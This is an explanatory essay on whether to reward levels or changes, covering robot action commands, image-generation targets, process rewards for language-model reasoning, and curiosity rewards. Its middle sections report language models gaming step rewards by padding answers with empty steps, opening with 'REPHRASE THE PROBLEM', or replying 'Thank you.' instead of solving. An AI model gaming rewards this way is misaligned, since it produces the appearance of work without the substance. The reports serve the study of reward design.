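Errors in step-by-step movements add up, as they do in long forecasts. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, prove that adding up the movements in a chunk of k commands can magnify the overall error by a factor of up to about (2k + 1)/π, which is 39 for 60 commands. If the errors are independent, the typical factor for 60 commands is about 5.5. The factor is 1 for absolute commands or distances from the start, because their errors don't add up.

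They tested both relative forms on a real robot arm that had to touch a cube, pick up a cup, and move a cup to another place. Distances from the start of the chunk worked better on all three tasks, by an average of about 10 percent or more, so they used this form for their main comparison with absolute commands.

### Relative commands against absolute ones

Feng and colleagues trained more than 500 policies and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. Some policies used regression, which outputs a chunk in one step and trains on the chunk's squared error. Others used flow matching, which starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a chunk.

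The table shows average scores out of 100 for the main comparison. Each is the average of seven real-robot results, scored by progress through the task, and one success rate averaged over ten simulated tasks.

| Command and type of policy | Absolute | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper position, regression | 63.4 | 78.4 |
| Joint angles, regression | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Gripper position, flow matching | 71.9 | 82.9 |
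| Joint angles, flow matching | 79.6 | 88.0 |

Relative commands did better in 28 of the 32 comparisons behind these averages. In the simulated tasks, for example, they raised the success rate of flow matching with joint angles from 32.3 to 48.0 percent. But they made almost no difference when the same kind of policy controlled two arms, with scores of 74.7 for absolute commands and 74.6 for relative ones.

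The policies differed in more than their target. Those with relative commands carried out 30 commands before looking at the scene again, and those with absolute commands carried out 60. Feng and colleagues chose these numbers because each worked best for its type of command. The results therefore give engineers a useful comparison of two well-tuned systems, but they don't show how the targets would compare if all the policies carried out the same number of commands before looking again.

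Feng and colleagues think relative commands are easier to learn because the policy mainly has to predict the immediate movement. With absolute commands, it has to work out exact coordinates from a camera image. Moving the gripper 2 centimetres to the left is the same relative command anywhere on the table, but a different absolute command in each place.

*SPACE* points out that with imperfect tracking, an arm moves less than commanded. With relative commands, these shortfalls add up. Suppose an arm starts at 30 centimetres and covers only 90 percent of the distance to each target. After five commands of +2 centimetres, each measured from the arm's current position, it has moved 9 centimetres instead of 10. If the commands are instead positions of 32, 34, 36, 38 and 40 centimetres, each one includes the distance left over from the last, so the arm ends only 0.2 centimetres short of 40. Measuring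 distances from the start of the chunk gives the same benefit until the next chunk begins, when a new camera image gives the policy a chance to correct the remaining error.

A policy's accuracy on recorded movements is also a poor predictor of whether the robot will succeed. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of policy, all with movements measured from the start of the chunk. The policies' average errors on recorded demonstrations were roughly similar and showed no consistent relation to success. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, for example, ordinary regression succeeded 38.8 percent of the time and flow matching 52.7 percent. Regression tends to average the different ways people perform a movement, and the result may be a movement no one would make.

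### New starting positions

Whether absolute or relative commands transfer better to a new starting position depends on what has moved. Suppose that in every demonstration the gripper starts at 30 cm and the cup is at 40 cm. If the gripper starts at 25 cm and the cup is still at 40 cm, the absolute command of 40 remains correct, but the relative command has to change from +10 to +15. If both have moved 10 cm further away, the relative command is still +10, but the absolute command has to be 50, which is outside the training range.

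Feng and colleagues didn't test either situation. They divided the work area into a grid of 36 squares and spread the objects evenly over it in both training and testing, which made the scores more reliable but meant the test positions resembled the training ones. In their tests of other kinds of transfer, relative commands kept their advantage when one policy learned from two types of robot, and when the researchers adapted a large policy already trained on other robot data.

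The type of position command mattered more in these transfer tests. Joint angles usually worked best on a single robot, but gripper positions had more of an advantage across robots. Two arms with different joints can hold their grippers in the same place, even though their joint angles aren't comparable.

### Three targets for removing noise

Flow matching is also a common way to generate images. During training, the designer mixes a clean image with random noise. Let t be the share of the clean image, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture:

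mixture = t × clean image + (1 − t) × noise

The network receives the mixture and t, and can learn to output the clean image, the noise or the velocity. The velocity is the direction from the noise to the image:

velocity = clean image − noise

It is also the rate at which the mixture changes as t increases. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict the velocity, moves the mixture a small step in that direction, and repeats. The flow-matching robots generate a chunk of commands the same way.

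Because the mixture and t are known, any one of the three quantities gives the other two:

- clean image = mixture + (1 − t) × velocity
- noise = mixture − t × velocity

Take one pixel with a clean value of 0.8, a noise value of −0.4 and a t of 0.25. The mixture is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the velocity is 1.2. The first formula gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, and the second gives −0.1 − 0.25 × 1.2 = −0.4. (The formulas break down at the very ends. At t = 0, for example, the mixture and the noise are the same, so knowing the noise reveals nothing about the image.)

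As with simulators, the designer can apply the loss to a different quantity from the one the network outputs. Dividing an error in the clean image by 1 − t gives the error in the velocity. At t = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the image becomes an error of 1 in the velocity, so the squared error is 100 times as large. At t = 0.1, it is only 1.2 times as large. Moving the loss from the image to the velocity doesn't change what the network has to compute, but it gives more weight to nearly finished pictures, just as moving from prices to returns gives more weight to cheap shares.

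### Why noise is hard to output

In *Back to Basics* (2025), Tianhong Li and Kaiming He argue that a network can output clean images much more easily than noise or velocity. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, and edges and textures follow patterns, so real images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Noise has no such patterns because each value is independent of the rest.

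Image networks often divide a picture into square patches. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers. To output the noise in it, the network has to carry 768 independent numbers from its input to its output. A linear layer that can pass on only 128 numbers preserves at most a sixth of the noise's variance. The same layer may be wide enough for a clean patch, because a photograph contains far less independent detail. Predicting the velocity causes the same difficulty as predicting the noise, because the velocity includes the noise.

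Predicting the clean image avoids the problem because the noise does not have to pass through the network. The noise is already in the mixture, so simple arithmetic recovers it once the network has estimated the image.

Li and He tested this with a plain Transformer that worked directly on pixels. They measured quality with the FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. On 256 by 256 pixel images, with 768 numbers per patch, the score was about 9 when the network output the clean image, 97 when it output the velocity and 372 when it output the noise. All three networks were trained with the loss on the velocity. Applying the loss to the image or the noise instead raised the clean-image network's score only slightly, to between 10 and 11.

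On 64-by-64-pixel images, with patches of 48 numbers, all three outputs scored about 3.5. A network of the same width has ample room for 48 independent numbers, so the choice of output hardly matters.

This also helps to explain why noise was the standard target for years. Ho, Jain and Abbeel reported in their 2020 diffusion paper that predicting the clean image had produced worse images in early experiments. Their published comparison of targets used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and their network had shortcuts that carried fine detail from the input to the output. Many later generators first compress the image, which leaves far fewer numbers per patch. The cleaning network in *Thermalizer* also predicts noise, with similar shortcuts and fields of only 64 by 64 points, and it works well enough to keep simulated fluids stable.

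Robot movements contain even fewer numbers than small images, so the choice of target should make little difference. A result from Yi and colleagues fits this expectation. Their ordinary flow-matching policy, which learned the velocity, succeeded on 52.7 percent of the kitchen tasks. A version that divided each movement into 512 possible values and learned to predict the finished command succeeded on 53.9 percent. This is only weak evidence, because the two policies differed in more than their targets.

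### What the network has to copy

In all three fields, simple arithmetic converts one target into the other, but the choice of target can change which part of the input the network has to copy. A simulator that outputs the next state has to reproduce most of the old one, so predicting the change is easier. An image generator that outputs noise or velocity has to reproduce the noise in its input, so predicting the level, the finished picture, is easier. Shortcuts that carry the input to the output can reduce this difference in difficulty, as they may have done in SFNO and the early image generators.

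The fields differ in what happens to errors after each prediction. A simulator may run for thousands of steps without new information, so the easier target can still be the less stable one, as it was for Aurora. A robot gets a new camera image after each chunk, which limits how long an error can build up, provided the policy detects the error. An image generator also feeds its output back in, but only for a limited number of steps, and it can produce any convincing picture rather than having to reproduce a particular sequence of events.

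## Scoring a language model's reasoning by level or by progress

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning in steps before answering. Developers can train this skill with reinforcement learning, treating the text so far as the state and the next step as the action. The simplest reward, called an outcome reward, depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It does not identify which step went wrong, so some developers add a process reward model, which scores every step. Each score is a level, because it rates the solution as it stands after that step. The developer can reward either these levels or the changes between them.

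### Why a sum of scores pays for more steps

Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards. Process reward models usually give each step a score between 0 and 1, so every extra step adds to the total, whether or not it helps. The agent that received more reward by hovering next to its goal than by reaching it had the same incentive to add steps.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed how much damage this can do. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its score.

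Suppose a solution has five sensible steps that score 0.9 each and a right answer, which adds 5. Its total score is 4.5 + 5 = 9.5. A second solution has the same five steps, then 50 empty steps that score 0.13 each, and a wrong answer, which adds nothing. Its total is higher, at 4.5 + 6.5 = 11. In one real example, the trained model wrote a few sensible steps followed by single-word steps such as "ready" and "nothing". The last of these still scored 0.13, and the whole answer scored 146.42.

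The table shows the percentage of competition problems the model solved on the MATH benchmark. In the first column of scores, the model always chose the most probable next word. In the second, it drew words at random according to their probabilities. An epoch is one pass through the training problems.

| Reward | Most probable words | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
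| Outcome only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome and step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Outcome and standardised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Outcome and standardised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Outcome and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Adding the raw step scores left the model far worse than before training. Standardising the scores only delayed the decline.

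A more accurate scorer would not have removed the incentive, because a process reward model scores each step for correctness, and a sentence that repeats an earlier correct result is also correct. Penalising length didn't reliably help either. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a good solution many times, the padded version could still score higher than the original, whether they subtracted a fixed penalty for each step or divided the scores by the number of steps.

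### Subtracting the next step's score

Clip and Delta, the two remedies in the table, stop the scores from accumulating. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a step that scores 0.9 gets 0 and a step that scores 0.13 gets -0.37, so adding steps never raises the total.

Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score:

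Delta reward for step k = score(k) − score(k+1)

Delta gives the last step no reward because the outcome reward already covers it, and it gives the second-to-last step its full score. For each earlier step, Delta subtracts the next step's score from that step's own, whereas a reward for progress would subtract the previous step's score. An earlier step therefore gets a negative reward when the next step scores higher.

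The training algorithm evaluates a step by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. The later scores cancel in this sum, which leaves the step's own score. The table shows this for a four-step solution, leaving out the outcome reward.

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Delta reward | Sum of Delta rewards from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.0 | +0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
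| 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

With raw scores as rewards, the first step gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps, so a longer solution raises its credit. Delta uses differences between scores as rewards, and these add up so that each step's total credit is just its own score, which is a level.

Delta's gain over the outcome reward, from 30.58 to 30.68 percent, is five more problems solved out of 5,000. Using both remedies solved 43 more. A score near 30 percent on a test of this size has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so even the larger gain could be chance. Results from other models make a small benefit more likely. Gao and colleagues trained six models with both remedies, and all six beat their outcome-only versions when answers were sampled randomly, by an average of 1.2 points. When the models chose the most probable words, the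 average gain was 0.4 points and one model did slightly worse.

Delta alone still gives the model a small incentive to delay finishing. If the final answer is equally likely to be right either way, writing "nothing" earns a credit of 0.13, while finishing earns 0. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive, because no step before the last can then earn more than 0.

### How Delta differs from potential-based shaping

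Potential-based shaping also adds differences between scores, but unlike Delta, it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. For the same four steps, suppose there is no discounting and the potential is 0 at the start and the end. The reward for each step is the new score minus the old one, which gives +0.9, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.8. The sums of the rewards from each step onwards are 0, −0.9, −0.6 and −0.8. Each sum is minus the score before the step, which is already fixed when the model chooses what to write.

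Under Delta, the sum is the score after the step, so it depends on which step the model chooses. Suppose that after step 1, the model can write a step that scores 0.6 or one that scores 0.8, and both are equally likely to lead to the right answer. Shaping credits both with −0.9. Delta credits them with 0.6 and 0.8, so it favours the second. Delta can therefore teach preferences that the outcome reward doesn't contain, including ones that come from the scorer's mistakes.

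Delta also depends on how the training algorithm assigns rewards to steps. Its rewards over a whole solution add up to the first step's score, so an algorithm that maximised this total exactly would ignore the scores of all later steps. Those later scores matter only because each is subtracted from the previous step's reward, and the algorithm leaves out earlier rewards when it evaluates a step.

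### Progress in another model's chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward progress in the ordinary sense. The reward for a step is the change in the chance that a model will reach the right answer if it continues from the text so far. They measure this change with a second model, which they call the prover.

The paper first explains the idea with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, tries several next steps from each, and keeps the best results. In the paper's example, the search keeps two partial solutions and tries three next steps in total. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a good state. Another raises it by 0.20 but starts from a worse state. Ranking by level keeps the harmful step and drops the worse state, along with the helpful step taken from it.

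Suppose the chances before the two steps were 0.60 and 0.30. The first step lowers the chance to 0.55 and the second raises it to 0.50, so the harmful first step ranks higher by level. If the ranking adds half of the change to each level, the first step scores 0.55 − 0.025 = 0.525 and the second scores 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60, so the second ranks higher.

If the search had to stop there, 0.55 would still be the better choice. The argument for using progress is that the search continues, and two partial solutions that grew from the same state may fail for the same reason. But ranking by progress alone would wrongly favor a step that raised the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.30 over one that kept it at 0.90. Setlur and colleagues therefore add progress to the level instead of using progress alone.

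In reinforcement learning, they likewise add the prover's progress to the outcome reward. The model they are training can't usefully be its own prover. Suppose it has a 0.3 chance of success and is equally likely to write a step that raises this to 0.5 or one that lowers it to 0.1. Outcome training already reinforces each step by how much better it is than the average, which is +0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second. The model's own progress has the same values, so adding it doubles the expected update without changing its direction, as doubling the outcome reward would.

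Using a prover other than the trained model can add information. If the trained model almost always fails after either of two steps, the outcome reward barely distinguishes them, but another prover might succeed half the time after one step and a tenth of the time after the other.

This works only because each step gets credit for its own progress and not for later progress. The changes in the prover's chance of success from any step to the end add up to its final chance minus its chance before that step. The final chance is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so crediting the step with the whole sum would just give it the outcome reward minus an amount fixed before the step.

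### Why the prover must be neither too weak nor too strong

Measured progress is zero at every step if the prover always fails or always succeeds. Setlur and colleagues vary the prover's strength by changing how many attempts a model gets, counting a success if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table compares a step after which a single attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time with one after which it succeeds 30 percent of the time.

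| Attempts | Chance after the worse step | Chance after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With four attempts, the prover separates the steps about twice as well as with one, but with 32 it barely separates them. In beam search with a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, provers with four attempts did better than those with two or 32.

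The prover's ranking of steps from best to worst should also roughly match the trained model's. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the trained model. The bound rises when progress measured under the prover varies more between the steps the model might write, and falls when the two rankings differ greatly.

Because the prover only has to tell steps apart, it can be weaker than the model it helps to train. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma was the best prover for both itself and the 9-billion-parameter version. The trained models soon became stronger than their provers but kept improving.

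Setlur and colleagues compared progress rewards with an outcome reward model, which is trained to estimate whether a finished answer is correct. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6 percent and required a fifth to a sixth as many training samples. In beam search, they raised accuracy by more than 8 percent and required a fifth to two-thirds as much computing power to reach the same accuracy.

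Differencing makes the labels noisier, as it does in forecasting. To label a partial solution, Setlur and colleagues had the prover complete it 20 times. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the label has a standard error of 0.11, and the difference between two such labels has a standard error of 0.16. Noise would therefore often hide a true improvement of 0.1. They averaged out some of this noise by training their scorer on more than 300,000 partial solutions.

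### Counting only the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) still scores each step by its level but uses the minimum of the scores instead of their sum. Its method, PURE, gives the lowest score to every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one, and gives later steps 0. If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the first two get 0.6 and the third gets 0. Extra steps can never raise the minimum, so a model can't increase its total reward by padding its reasoning.

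The scorer could give negative scores to incorrect steps, and summing the step scores caused another failure. The model learned to write introductory remarks about the problem, which scored well, and to avoid attempting a solution, because an attempt risked a penalty. Training collapsed after 25 updates. Training with the minimum step score instead of the sum stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

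The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. For the last column, Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for only a tenth of the training problems and relied on step scores for the rest.

| Model | Before training | Outcome only | Minimum step score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
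| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Step scores alone did about as well as outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy in about 30 percent of the training steps. Combining the two did better for all three models, but the largest gain depends mostly on one small test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 5 points, of which 4.5 come from nine more correct answers on AMC23, which has only 40 questions. The other two models gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, spread over more of the benchmarks. All the figures come from the best version of each model saved during training, which biases them somewhat upward.

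Scoring a solution by its lowest level gives the model no credit for recovering from a mistake. Suppose the chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after an error, then rises to 0.7 after the model corrects it. The lowest level is 0.2, however good the correction. A reward for progress subtracts 0.4 for the error and adds 0.5 for the correction.

### Measuring progress by making the model answer early

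Progress can be measured without a learned scorer. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (Yue, Dong and colleagues, 2025) aims to shorten the long, repetitive reasoning of models that check themselves too often. The method cuts the reasoning at words such as "however" and "wait", makes the model answer several times from each cut, and counts how many answers are correct. The reward for each step is the change in this accuracy. Yue and colleagues rejected the level of accuracy as a reward because it is never negative, so it can't penalise a useless step.

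Most changes were zero, since a model often needs several steps before its accuracy moves. If accuracy at four successive cuts is 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, only the last step gets credit, although the earlier ones may have prepared for it. Yue and colleagues therefore give a step with no effect a discounted share of the next clear change. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three steps get 0.49, 0.54 and 0.60.

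The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Length is in tokens, the words and word fragments the model writes.

| Reward | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.7% | 9,127 |
| Outcome only | 46.0% | 7,675 |
| Outcome and plain changes | 45.5% | 5,820 |
| Outcome and changes with look-ahead | 46.2% | 4,502 |

Compared with the outcome reward alone, the full method made answers 41 percent shorter and left accuracy almost unchanged. Rewarding the change therefore worked well for removing useless steps but didn't help the model solve more problems.

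Looking ahead also stops the rewards for gains and losses in accuracy from cancelling out. The three rewards in the example add up to 1.63, although accuracy rose by only 0.6. If the next step brought accuracy back down to 0.2, the model would lose 0.6 and still have a total reward of 1.03, even though accuracy had returned to where it began. A model could in principle exploit this by approaching each improvement slowly and losing it quickly, but the shorter answers suggest that this model did not.

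### Rewarding each turn of a search

An agent that answers questions by searching documents works in turns, each with a query and a result. Information gain-based policy optimization (IGPO) rewards each turn according to how much it raises the model's probability of the right answer. If that probability is 0.1 before a search and 0.4 after it, the reward is 0.3. The final turn receives the outcome reward.

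In *A²TGPO*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) reran IGPO and tested a revised version of it. The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers on four benchmarks whose questions require facts from more than one document. The outcome-only method is GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average.

| Model | Outcome only | IGPO | A²TGPO |
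|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.02 | 44.88 | 48.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.76 | 47.07 | 48.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.19 | 43.43 | 45.75 |

IGPO did worse than the outcome reward on one model and barely better on the others. Chen and colleagues blame how it processes the changes, standardising the rewards of all turns together and then adding them up. The first search usually brings the largest gain because the agent has retrieved nothing before it, so later searches score poorly by comparison even when they are useful.

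Standardising also makes the number of turns matter again. Suppose the average gain is 0.1 per turn, and two agents each raise the probability by 0.4, the first in two turns and the second in four. Once IGPO subtracts the average from every turn, the first agent has a total of 0.2 and the second has 0.

A²TGPO compares each turn only with the same-numbered turn in other attempts. It also divides each sum by the square root of the number of terms so that, under the square-root law, long sums don't outweigh short ones. These two changes raised the score for Qwen3-4B from 44.88 to 46.71, only 0.7 points above the score with the outcome reward. The rest of the gain came from allowing larger updates after informative turns. A²TGPO's lead is also smaller over DAPO, a stronger outcome-only method that samples about three times as many answers. A²TGPO beats DAPO by 1.4, 0.9 and 2.2 points on the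 three models.

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) computes the gain with a frozen copy of the model, so the measure doesn't change during training. The reward is the change in the logarithm of the probability, much like a log return. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 gets the same reward as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, whereas IGPO would give the second rise 40 times the reward of the first.

Dou trained a model with 3 billion parameters and scored it by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with the correct answer's. With only an outcome reward, F1 rose from 0.252 to 0.430 after 50 training steps and then collapsed to 0. The collapse came from answers in the wrong format, which received a penalty of −2. Once every answer in a group had the same penalty, none was better than the average, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. With the turn rewards, F1 reached 0.518.

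After 50 steps, before the collapse, both versions scored 0.43. The turn rewards may therefore have helped mainly by preventing all the answers in a group from getting the same reward, which other varied rewards might also do. Each group contained only two answers, so identical rewards were especially likely.

The change in probability can also guide training without serving as a reward. When a turn makes the right answer less likely, *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) goes back to that point and tries several alternatives. It tends to continue those that raise the probability most. This makes promising turns more common than they would otherwise be, so *TreeHCA* gives them less weight when it assigns credit. If one turn doubles the probability and another halves it, the first gets a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.8.

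*TreeHCA* rewards only a correct final answer. A turn that raises the probability without helping may lead to more exploration, but it receives no reward of its own. Mukherjee and colleagues report more exactly correct answers overall than every method they compared it with, on three models and seven benchmarks.

### Whether the target or the scorer caused the exploit

When a model exploits step rewards, the problem may come from rewarding levels or changes, or from the scores themselves. Keeping the same scorer and switching the target can show which. Setlur and colleagues did this by rewarding the prover's chance of success instead of the change in it. The trained model then began its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and followed that with a single rushed step. When asked how many ways a club of 25 can choose a committee of four, it answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

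The scorer judged the opening correctly. A capable prover can solve a problem just as well after someone has rephrased it, so its chance of success might be 0.9 both before and after. Scoring by level gives the rephrasing 0.9 and scoring by change gives it 0, so the fault lies in scoring by level.

The swap made a difference because subtracting the chance before a step removes noise from training. Training samples only a few steps, and without the subtraction, a reward of 0.9 strongly reinforces whichever one happens to come up. The expected update stays the same, since the chance before a step is the same for every step the model might write.

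The scorer caused a failure that Cheng and colleagues saw in every run that used only step scores. After about 270 updates with the minimum step score, the model began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so its high ratings for these openings couldn't take into account that no solution followed. Outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented this. A reward for progress might have helped too, because a prover's chance of success would be about the same before and after "Thank you.", but Cheng and colleagues didn't test one.

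The scorers used for outcome rewards can also fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that used both kinds of reward, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the automatic checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

Clear exploits of a reward for change are harder to find in these experiments, and the nearest candidate is in Dou's results. Between training steps 100 and 200, the weight on the turn rewards rose from 0.2 to 0.3. F1 went up, but exactly correct answers fell from 24.2 to 15.0 percent, and answers in the wrong format rose from 4.4 to 12.3 percent. The model may have been learning to earn more turn rewards in ways that made its final answers worse. Or it may have been learning to give longer answers that overlap with the correct one without matching it, which is closer to Dou's own explanation.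 A run with a constant weight would help distinguish these explanations.

An agent that can write freely might also raise a probability-based score without finding any evidence. Language models tend to repeat words that are already in the text, so listing ten plausible answers could make the right one more probable. The reward for change would count this as progress, because subtracting the earlier score still leaves the increase.

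Researchers could check for this by making the model answer from each point in its reasoning, as Yue and colleagues do, and comparing its accuracy with the probability it assigns to the right answer. If the probability rises after such a list but the accuracy doesn't, the problem is in the scorer. If both rise and fall together and the model still gains reward by going back and forth, the problem is in how the rewards add up.

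## Progress as a reward for exploration and for physical tasks

The step rewards for language models need a known right answer, or at least a reliable way to score the work. A robot in an unfamiliar building may have neither, and it can wander for hours without reaching the one place that gives a reward. Researchers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates from its own learning. In a common design, a world model predicts what the agent will observe next, and the reward depends on the prediction error. The designer can reward either the level of that error or how much it falls.

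### Curiosity and the noisy television

Suppose a robot visits a kitchen five times, and its prediction errors there are 10, 6, 3, 1 and 1. A television in the next room shows random noise, so the error there is 7 on every visit. If the robot's reward is the size of its error, the kitchen gives more reward on the first visit, but the television gives more on every later visit. If the reward is the fall in error since the previous visit, the kitchen gives 4, 3, 2 and 0, and the television gives nothing. The kitchen's rewards add up to the first error minus the last, so they can't total more than 9, and the robot eventually has a reason to look elsewhere.

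*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described both the trap and this remedy. Schmidhuber had earlier proposed rewarding an agent for any mismatch between prediction and reality, but in a partly random environment such an agent concentrates on whatever it can't predict. The 1991 design added a second network that learned how reliable the world model was in each situation. The agent's reward was the change in this estimate, so it lost reward when reliability fell. In a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed, the model's error on the fixed ones fell up to ten times as fast as with random exploration.

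The television itself came later, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), where Burda and colleagues put one in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed learning in agents rewarded for their prediction error, but in long runs some still learned to collect the maze's reward consistently. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes what is evidently the same experiment more dramatically, reporting that the agent stops moving and switches channels forever.

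Rewards for novelty have a similar weakness. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate another whose random parameters never change, and rewards the agent for observations where the imitation is poor. The reward shrinks as an observation becomes familiar, but noise keeps earning it because every screen is new. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent that was only trying to reach a goal. The television reduced the two agents' success rates by similar amounts, about 11 and 8 percent.

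### False progress

Noise never becomes more predictable, but an agent can still earn a reward for progress on it if progress is measured on the observation the model has just learned from. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 at random and the model predicts 0.5. If the pixel is 1, the error is 0.5. The model then moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55, which reduces the error on that observation to 0.45. The agent earns 0.05 for progress, although the next pixel is just as unpredictable. A model that learns this way always cuts its error on the latest observation by a tenth. The reward for progress is therefore always a tenth of the reward for error, and the agent is as drawn to the noisy television as it would be if it were rewarded for error.

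Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warn that comparing errors just before and after a single experience doesn't work for learners that memorise at once, and is sensitive to chance. Measuring the new error on a fresh observation removes the bias from memorisation but not the noise. If each measured error has a random part with a standard deviation of 1, an agent would need to average about 800 independent differences to distinguish a real fall of 0.1 from no fall.

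Averaging over recent experience causes another problem when the robot changes activity. Suppose its error is 8 when it grips objects and 2 when it watches a ball. Switching from gripping to watching lowers its latest error by 6, although it has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues expect such a robot to become unstable and seek sudden shifts between activities. A far-sighted robot that also loses reward when its error rises would do best to switch once to its most predictable activity and stay there, which is no better for learning.

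Their own system therefore divides the robot's experience into regions of similar situations, each with its own predictor and record of errors, so that it compares errors only between similar situations. Within a region, it typically averages the error over about 25 experiences and compares the result with the same average 15 experiences earlier. A physical robot using this system on a baby's play mat first spent its time on things that were easy to learn, then moved on to harder ones, and avoided situations where it could learn nothing.

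### Tests on noisy grids and mazes

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares several rewards on a 30-by-30 grid. Each square in one half always shows the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, while squares in the other half show a new random picture on every visit, so even a perfect model has an error of about 7.07 there. The table shows the model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

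| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited squares | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above a learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.74 |

Rewarding progress worked far better than rewarding error but worse than moving at random, which is a strong baseline here because the grid has no obstacles. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the shortfall to noise in single measurements. Their measure of progress may also have kept rewarding noise, as in the pixel example, because it compares errors on the same observation before and after one training step. Schmidhuber's original reward used the second network's estimate instead, so this result doesn't show how well it would have done.

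The most successful practical method in the table rewards a level. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the error that remains after each training step. Its prediction soon approximates the noise floor, the error that no amount of learning can remove. The agent's reward is its current error minus this noise floor. The reward is about 7 − 7 = 0 in front of the television and 5 − 0 = 5 in a learnable place with an error of 5.

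Bhaskara and Wang derive this reward from progress. The future drops in error at a place add up to its current error minus its final error, so the agent is rewarded in advance for all the progress still available there. The critic also pools many visits, which makes its estimate steadier than a single measurement. The estimate came within 5 percent of the true noise floor after 400 steps. With this reward, the world model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 34,400 for one-step progress.

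*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) kept progress as the reward and improved how it is measured. One network predicts the error that the previous version of the world model would have made on a new observation, and the reward is that prediction minus the current version's error. This way, only the current error is a single noisy measurement. The errors are on a logarithmic scale, so halving an error earns the same reward whether it was large or small.

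They tested the method on MountainCar, a task in which a car moves through a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of possible situations that each of five of the seven methods reached.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Error in predicting what the agent can control | 90.9 | 12.8 |
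| Distance from earlier situations | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |

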